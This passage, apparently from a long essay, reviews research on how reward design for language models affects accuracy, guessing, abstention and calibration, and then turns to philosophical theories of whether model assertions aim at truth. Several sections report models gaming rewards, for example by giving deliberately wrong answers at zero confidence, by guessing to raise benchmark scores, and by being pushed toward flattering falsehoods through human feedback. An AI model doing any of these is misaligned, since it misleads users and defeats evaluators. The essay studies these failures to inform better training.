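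Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a useful habit the model already had, which was using Python in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share with Python eventually reached 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, roughly half of the observed gain. They also produced much of the effect without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model lacked the skill to solve problems this way.

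Clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, may explain how a random reward can strengthen a habit. It limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. When researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance.

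The controls limit what one can conclude. Spurious rewards mostly failed to improve the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers also used the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition held after the Qwen model's training data ended. On that test, rewards for correct answers clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

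Other researchers have disputed both the result and the explanation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that such comparisons understate how well the models did before training, and that any gain should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorised test problems. They generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, and found that only correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

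But memorisation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in models from the Llama and QwQ families, and calculated that the bias from clipping is too weak to account for them. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues keep the clipping explanation but state that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in ability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as a control when testing a new training method.

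The newest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies* by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), used newly generated problems so that leaked answers could not explain the results. The researchers applied rewards to versions of one OLMo model saved at different points in its text prediction training. Even correct rewards improved the early versions only a little. Two versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so text prediction had given one of them far more for the reward to build on. Random rewards produced large gains only in versions from the last phase of text prediction, when the developers added selected high-quality and task-focused text.

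They also trained two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, which Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for, since both versions were rewarded for the same wrong answers. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

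These results conflict with Wu and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the large gains come from the best runs. For example, when the later version trained on answers from the earlier one, its score rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Picking the best of the 16 models also requires the correct answers.

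## Guessing and confidence under right-or-wrong grading

Even with a flawless answer key, a checker can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. If it answers "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, whereas "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of such questions, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know", though nearly all its guesses are false.

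### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right.

Under GRPO, this small advantage steadily pushes the model toward guessing. Suppose that four of a group's eight answers are guesses and four are "I don't know". If one guess happens to be right, training makes that answer more probable and the other seven less probable, including every "I don't know". If no guess is right, the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore makes "I don't know" less probable after some groups and never makes it more probable.

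Making errors cost something changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one lose $L$ and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average by answering. That is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for an error, $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at 5% | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
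|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The threshold is the same when a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

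### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a partly false answer can still outscore an admission of ignorance.

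The effect on rankings can be large. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
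| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 per error would reverse the ranking. In an earlier run that OpenAI published, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%, compared with 24% and 75% for o4-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered many more questions, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right. So it had mostly been abstaining on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly.

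Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They tested whether this would give developers a reason to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives scores without and then with the method for four models that were among the strongest in February 2026, when they ran the test. "Net score" means that each error subtracts 1 point.

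| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Net score, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

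The error rate is accuracy minus net score. When the questions didn't state the scoring, the method cut error rates from 28–47% to 9–20% but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the method improved both measures for all four models.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the method for the case where errors carry no penalty. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The stronger evidence for open rubrics is that models responded to the stated penalty. Even without the method, stating a penalty of 1 per error raised every model's net score. But at penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues also concede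 that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, which makes ordinary questions the more realistic test.

### What right-or-wrong training does to a model

Training with right-or-wrong rewards seems to make models more confident than their accuracy justifies. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence was higher, also grew, from 0.312 to 0.362.

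One likely reason is that right-or-wrong grading, unlike text prediction, pays a model to give its likeliest answer every time. If its evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another answer 40%, training pushes it towards always giving the first, though its evidence is no better than before. Ma and colleagues prove a related result, that the objective is at its maximum when all the probability is on a single correct response. (Spreading the probability over several correct responses would do equally well.)

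Training can also make a model less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on unanswerable questions before and after. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On one set of flawed word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models, in some cases by more than 80%, and most models then declined fewer than 10% of the questions.

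One of their examples is a competition problem about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Somebody erases one number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, but the researchers removed that condition. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits the remaining information, but so do 7, 21 and 40, so the model had no grounds for choosing 37.

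As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the flawed word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It also declined 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, even though this training used only math problems. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly changed on the word problems. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by less than 5 percentage points, but it fell by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems.

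The researchers conclude that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. The reward scheme supports a narrower conclusion, because it rewards "I don't know" only when the question has no answer. If a model has a 5% chance of solving an answerable problem, declining still earns 0 and guessing still earns 0.05 on average. The training therefore encourages a model to recognise defective questions, but not to admit that a sound question is too hard for it. Even when a model recognises a defective question, its reasoning may be poor. On the blackboard problem, the retrained model correctly replied "I don't know", but it explained that infinitely many combinations would fit, when there are only four.

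### Rewards for abstaining

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, rewards admitting ignorance more than giving a false answer, whether or not the question has an answer. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. With this penalty of 1 per error, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. GRPO can then learn from a group that contains only false answers and "I don't know". Each "I don't know" gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would give every response in the group the same score.

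The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, $a$, while keeping the rewards for correct and false answers at 1 and −1. A model should answer when its expected reward for doing so, $2p - 1$, exceeds $a$, which is the same as $p$ exceeding $(1+a)/2$. Setting $a$ to −1 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The table covers Llama 3.1 8B answering factual questions from the CRAG dataset with retrieved documents.

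| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results are in the direction the thresholds predict. Compared with right-or-wrong grading, a reward of 0 for abstaining halved the number of false answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The drop in accuracy was larger on average over four sets of questions, where correct answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4% and false ones from 47.7% to 18.8%. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL's model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards gave false answers to nearly all of them.

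Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining works best. But they measure truthfulness as correct answers minus false ones, which gives the same credits as the neutral reward, so that reward is likely to score best. If an abstention counted as half a correct answer, the reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score higher than the neutral one, by 51.6 points to 49.2.

### Rewards for honest confidence

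A threshold forces a choice between asserting an answer and withholding it. A model could instead give its best answer along with a probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After reasoning about a question, the model states an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

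$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that meteorologists have used since 1950. A correct answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the model does best by stating $q = p$, which scores $p^2$ on average. Any difference between $q$ and $p$ lowers the expected score by the square of that difference. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.20. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Another answer with a 30% chance would score at most 0.09 on average.

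Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

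| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and its confidence was off by 37 points, the same error it would have had by claiming certainty every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on the kind of question it was trained on, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions, it halved the error relative to the untrained model, to 21 points, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

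The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from the instruction to reason about uncertainty. When the researchers gave that instruction to the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the instruction had an error of 0.09.

### Which confidence rewards can be gamed

Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward doesn't always work. If the reward consisted of the squared-error term alone, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would lose nothing. The model would therefore do best by giving answers it was sure were false.

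In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the credit of 1 for a correct answer is just large enough to stop a model from scoring higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. It would not be enough with the log score, which penalises confident errors without limit. An honest answer at 60% confidence would then, on average, earn 0.60 for correctness but lose 0.67 in log score, so it would score less than a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which would score 0.

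Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this problem. Let a correct answer with stated confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$, and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. They require that misstating confidence never pays, that honest answers earn no less as the chance of being right rises, and that stating higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, this holds exactly when there is a weight $w(c)$, never negative, such that

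$$f'(c) = w(c), \qquad g'(c) = -\frac{c}{1-c}\,w(c), \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f'$ and $g'$ are the rates at which the rewards change with confidence, and $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the rewards as confidence approaches zero.

The factor $c/(1-c)$ is the penalty that makes $c$ the threshold for answering in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. As a model raises its stated confidence $c$, its average reward changes at the rate $p\,w(c) - (1-p)\frac{c}{1-c}w(c)$, which simplifies to $w(c)\frac{p-c}{1-c}$. If $w$ is positive, this rate is positive when $c$ is below $p$ and negative when $c$ is above it, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its confidence honestly, at $c = p$. To rule out deliberate errors, the condition on $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ requires a right answer to earn at least as much reward as a wrong one when stated confidence is close to zero.

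This connects rewards for confidence to rewards for abstaining. RLCR has the weight $2(1-c)$, so its average reward is the same as drawing an abstention threshold at random, with low thresholds more likely, and counting the model as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. A plain right-or-wrong reward has a weight of zero everywhere. It meets the conditions only weakly, because the model neither gains nor loses reward by misstating its confidence.

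Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on several small models. The table covers Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, trained either on HotpotQA questions with some of the sources removed or on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. When the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, it earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt.

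| Reward | Deliberate errors pay below | HotpotQA accuracy, easy questions | Hard questions | DeepMath accuracy, easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
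| Squared error only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Equal weight on every threshold | Never | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

On HotpotQA, rewards that can be gamed hurt accuracy most on the hard questions, where an honest attempt was most likely to fall below the threshold. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reward for abstaining would encourage the same reply to a question the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly. When the penalty is twice the squared error, the reward has the same 50% threshold as TruthRL's. The fault is that it doesn't distinguish "Unknown" from an invented answer that the model could be sure is wrong. On DeepMath, the models also stopped trying to solve problems they could have learned to solve.

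The reward in the last row of the table puts equal weight on every threshold and meets all the theory's conditions, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell by 20 points. Two of the rewards that can be gamed did little damage to easy problems in another mathematics set, BigMath, where the model was usually right. The conditions may not predict the results of training, because they describe what an ideal learner would do and training may stop well short of that.

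### Why honest confidence is hard to train

How much accuracy RLCR loses seems to depend on the model and the task. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss when they trained on mathematics (72.7%, compared with 72.9% for a right-or-wrong reward). Ma and colleagues found a larger loss with Qwen3-8B. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR's accuracy was 4.3% below that of their own method, which roughly matched right-or-wrong training.

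They attribute this to a conflict during training. If an overconfident model tends to be right more often when it is more confident, then lowering its average confidence by making confident responses rarer would also make correct responses rarer. The theorem behind RLCR doesn't rule this out, because it compares the rewards for finished answers and doesn't cover how training produces them. Ma and colleagues therefore use correctness to reward only the reasoning and answer, and calibration to reward only the stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128.

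A model also has to state different confidence levels before training can reinforce the right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models almost always stated one of a few high values before training. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. If a model states "20%" once in a thousand attempts, a small group of answers will rarely include it, so training has little chance to reinforce it.

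RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error in their experiment, but the model's confidence became no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust.

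Wang and colleagues propose adding an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question from the model and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, correct answers get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, so the average over all the answers is still 0.30. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, but learns the reasoning only from correct answers. Across 16 benchmarks, this stage improved calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

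Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, try to improve calibration without rewarding stated confidence. They note that outcome-based training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a confident success. Before the checker scores a response, they ask the same model to predict whether it will succeed. If the prediction is wrong, the response counts double in training. On science questions, 23.9% of predicted successes were failures by the end of training, compared with 34.2% under the original method.

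Average accuracy also rose, from 63.0% to 64.0%, but giving extra weight to responses at random raised it to 65.4%, so the predictions don't explain that gain. The method also doubles the usual reinforcement for a guess that the model expected to fail but that happened to be right. The training may teach the model to predict its own successes better, but it does not teach it to guess less.

### True answers and answers likely to be true

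If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and answers them all, about 30 answers will be true and 70 false. Under right-or-wrong grading, this earns about 30 points, while saying "I don't know" every time earns none. With a penalty of 1 point per error, answering them all earns about −40. The checker's verdicts are the same under both schemes. An objective can therefore give true answers the highest score on every question and still favour a policy of making mostly false assertions.

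A penalty for errors favours answering only when the answer is likely enough to be true. The penalty works on average over many questions, because the checker still grades only whether each answer is right. A lucky guess earns the full 1 point, and a well-supported answer that happens to be false loses as much as a completely invented one. Guessing stops being worthwhile because a model that gets 30 answers right by luck is also penalised for the 70 it gets wrong.

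Under RLCR, a model loses nothing by answering every question, because honest confidence earns $p^2$, which is never negative. Asked for the stranger's birthday, it does best to name a date and give it a 0.3% chance of being right. That report is honest, but Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore such warnings, and that a model could be perfectly calibrated while giving only false answers, each with a confidence of zero. Someone other than the model has to decide which answers to assert. A developer could do this by hiding answers below some level of confidence, provided that the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

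Someone also has to decide how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it. TruthRL's threshold is 50% for every question, so a model trained on its reward does best to state a drug dose even when it has only a 51% chance of being right.

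## What each objective makes a model's assertions aimed at

Suppose a model trained with TruthRL states a drug dose that has a 51% chance of being right, and the dose is wrong. The model did what scores best on average, but it still seems natural to say that the answer failed, as a smoke alarm fails when it doesn't go off during a fire. Calling it a failure assumes that the answer was supposed to be true. One philosophical theory explains how an answer can be supposed to be true without relying on anything in the model's mind.

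### What training kept a disposition for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the theory for living things and for language. A trait's selected function is whatever it did in the past that explains why selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped past animals survive and reproduce and the noise didn't. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that it has failed.

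Learned dispositions can have functions too. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) uses Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which learning from feedback can determine what counts as success, just as natural selection can. Williams illustrates natural selection with a frog that snaps at small black things flying past. The disposition survived because those things were mostly flies, and flies are food, so the frog fails when it catches a small black thing that isn't food.

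Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a language model is a selection process in the relevant sense, because parameter settings that reduce the loss tend to persist. Unlike evolution, where mutations are random, training moves the parameters towards a lower loss. They think this difference is irrelevant because both processes separate what a system is supposed to do from what it does by accident.

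Under the theory, we can test whether a model's answers have truth as their function by asking whether training would have made an output less probable *because* it was false. Suppose raters dislike long answers, and the false answers happen to be long. Training will make false answers rarer, but only because they are long. The test therefore requires comparing answers that differ in truth but are otherwise as similar as possible.

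An answer can have this function without being reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator. The reaction still has the function of detecting predators, even if most alarms are false.

### Text prediction and the capital of Poland

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A language model also writes "Warsaw", which is a failure if its task is to name the capital but a success if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that text prediction supports only the second description of the task, because its feedback doesn't depend on whether a likely continuation is true.

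*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) reports that the philosopher Patrick Butlin drew a similar conclusion in 2021. Butlin called the prediction task "intralinguistic", meaning it concerns only relations between words, and doubted that it could give a model any function involving the world. Butlin has since modified this view. Grindrod agrees with this description of the task and adds a thought experiment in which a model learns to predict text in an artificial language whose words refer to nothing. Training would work as usual, even though the text would have no facts to get right or wrong.

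Krestnikov's experiments come close to the selection test. When correct solutions and solutions that followed a false rule were equally common, models mostly favoured neither. Training did not select against the false solutions for being false.

A text predictor's score depends on the word the writer wrote, and the facts affect that score only through their influence on the writer. People write "Paris" when naming the capital of France because Paris is the capital. If the capital were Lyon, they would have written "Lyon", and training would have favoured that instead. Coelho Mollo and Millière use causal chains of this kind to argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. A chain that is good enough for reference may still be too indirect for function, however.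 By contrast, whether a frog gets nourishment from what it snaps at depends directly on whether that thing is food.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, so that training selects for it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity that stood for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If this internal record of the board had been wrong during training, the predictions would have been worse and training would have tended to correct it, so the record passes the selection test.

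Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, accept that a text predictor may contain a true model of the world, but deny that truth is the standard for judging it. They compare belief with imagination. Someone who wrongly believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. They argue that a false representation in a text predictor is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. Training would favour an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world if it helped the predictor learn the text better.

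The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Both allow that training can favour an accurate representation where accuracy improves prediction, as with the Othello board, but neither gives a reason to think that the model's sentences have the function of being true. With the rumour forums, training would keep the model's representation of joints because it was accurate, and its prediction of the myth because that prediction matched the forum's posts.

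Grindrod instead looks for the function in the words. On Millikan's account, a form of words stays in use because it does something for both speakers and hearers, and declarative sentences do so by giving hearers true beliefs. A language model learns from the history of how people have used words, and Grindrod argues that its sentences continue this history and so inherit the same functions. If so, "Yes, it can give you arthritis" is supposed to give the reader a true belief, even when it comes from a base model. But the sentence would have the same function on a misprinted poster, so it doesn't follow that training gave the model a disposition to say true things.

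Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that even a pure text predictor can briefly acquire a function concerning the world from examples in its prompt. Given some colour names and the numerical codes that screens use for them, GPT-3 could produce codes for other colours. Whether a code is right depends on the colour, so the examples seem to set a standard outside language. In the same study, GPT-3 also learned to label directions in grids that the researchers had rotated, so that the correct labels no longer matched the ordinary meanings of "left" and "right". This suggests that the standard comes from the examples rather than the world. A model that follows its examples gives true answers only if the examples are true.

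### Human feedback as a source of truth or of flattery

Several of these philosophers think RLHF introduces truth as a standard for a model's assertions. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. In RLHF, developers typically tell raters to reward honesty or truthfulness, among other things, and some of the prompts are factual questions with one true answer. Training then rewards the model partly for matching reality, which gives it a standard that false answers fail. Hofweber and colleagues similarly argue that feedback rewarding truthfulness can turn a model's internal representations into beliefs. Williams also treats RLHF as different from text prediction, because raters judge what an answer means.

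DeVilling also starts from what RLHF rewards, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A model with no access to tracking data, when asked when a package will arrive, says three to five business days. DeVilling argues that raters reward such answers for being polite, complete and confident, and mark down admissions of ignorance. On this account, training makes a model seem more reliable without pushing it towards truth, which DeVilling calls "structural indifference". The experiments in which training on approval increased flattery and unsupported claims seem to favour DeVilling's view.

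Both sides infer a general function from a general description of human feedback. On the selection theory, though, the function depends on what raters actually responded to, which can differ between types of question. An instruction to reward truth shows what the developers wanted, but raters can mark down a false answer for being false only if they can tell that it is. The table gives invented average ratings, out of 10, for answers that differ in truth and polish.

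| Question | Plain and true | Plain and false | Polished and true | Polished and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| An obscure poet's birthday, which raters don't look up | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, with raters who believe the myth | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

On the capital, a false answer scores 6 points lower than an equally polished true one, while polish adds only 1 point. On the poet's birthday, truth makes no difference and polish adds 4 points. On knuckles, the false answer scores 3 points higher. If the model can distinguish these types of question, training can give it a different disposition for each. It would name the right capital because that answer is true, give the poet a birthday because a definite date sounds well informed, and repeat the knuckle myth because raters believe it. Otherwise, a single disposition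 has to cover all three, and truth is only part of the reason training kept it.

The reward model complicates this, because it scores answers that no rater has seen. Suppose raters looked up a hundred poets and marked down the invented birthdays. If the reward model has no information about the next poet's birthday, it can't mark down an invented one for being false. It may instead have learned to penalise exact dates for obscure people. It would then penalise a correct date as much as a false one, even though it learned to do so because raters had marked down false dates.

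DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence is therefore too strong, at least for questions where the raters know the answer and the reward model has learned to recognise it. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured corrections over agreement with a user's mistake on most prompts. This doesn't prove that the models responded to truth, since they may have favoured the way corrections are usually written. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, by contrast, overstates the role of truth. It works for the capital of France, but they extend it to a general function of producing factually correct statements.

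Reynolds (2026) predicts in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that feedback based on human preferences will improve how well answers suit the conversation before it improves their "answerability", meaning how far a mismatch with the facts can affect what the system says or later withdraws. The experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this prediction, since approval rose while correctness barely changed, but it covered only two tasks, both of which the judges found difficult.

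Grindrod has a different objection to giving human feedback this role. Base models such as GPT-3 already produced impressive text, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure at the end of training determined whether a model's states represent anything. This doubt is reasonable about meaning but less convincing about function. A stone gets its weight from the river that shaped it, but it becomes a doorstop when somebody keeps it to hold a door open. Similarly, text prediction can supply most of a model's abilities while a shorter stage of training determines which of its answers are kept, and why.

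### What the designers intended

If developers build chatbots to tell the truth, that purpose might make the chatbots' assertions aimed at truth, regardless of what raters do. Wheeler defends a view like this in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. When Wheeler's thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth. It has no intentions of its own, but it does what its makers designed it to do. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's designers likewise meant it to produce true sentences in reply to questions, and largely succeeded. Its sentences therefore really are true or false, and aren't just marks that people can read that way. An identical system that arose by accident would not have this function.

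A thing's selected function matches its designer's purpose when the designer discards versions that don't serve that purpose. Developers can do this when they choose between versions of a model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. A developer who withdraws a version because it states falsehoods is selecting for truth, even if the raters weren't.

But a developer can want true answers and still train on ratings that reward flattery. A flattering falsehood then fails to serve the developer's purpose, even though it performs the function that training gave it. A user can appeal to that purpose when complaining about the answer, but explaining why the model keeps flattering people requires looking at its training.

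### Bullshit and indifference

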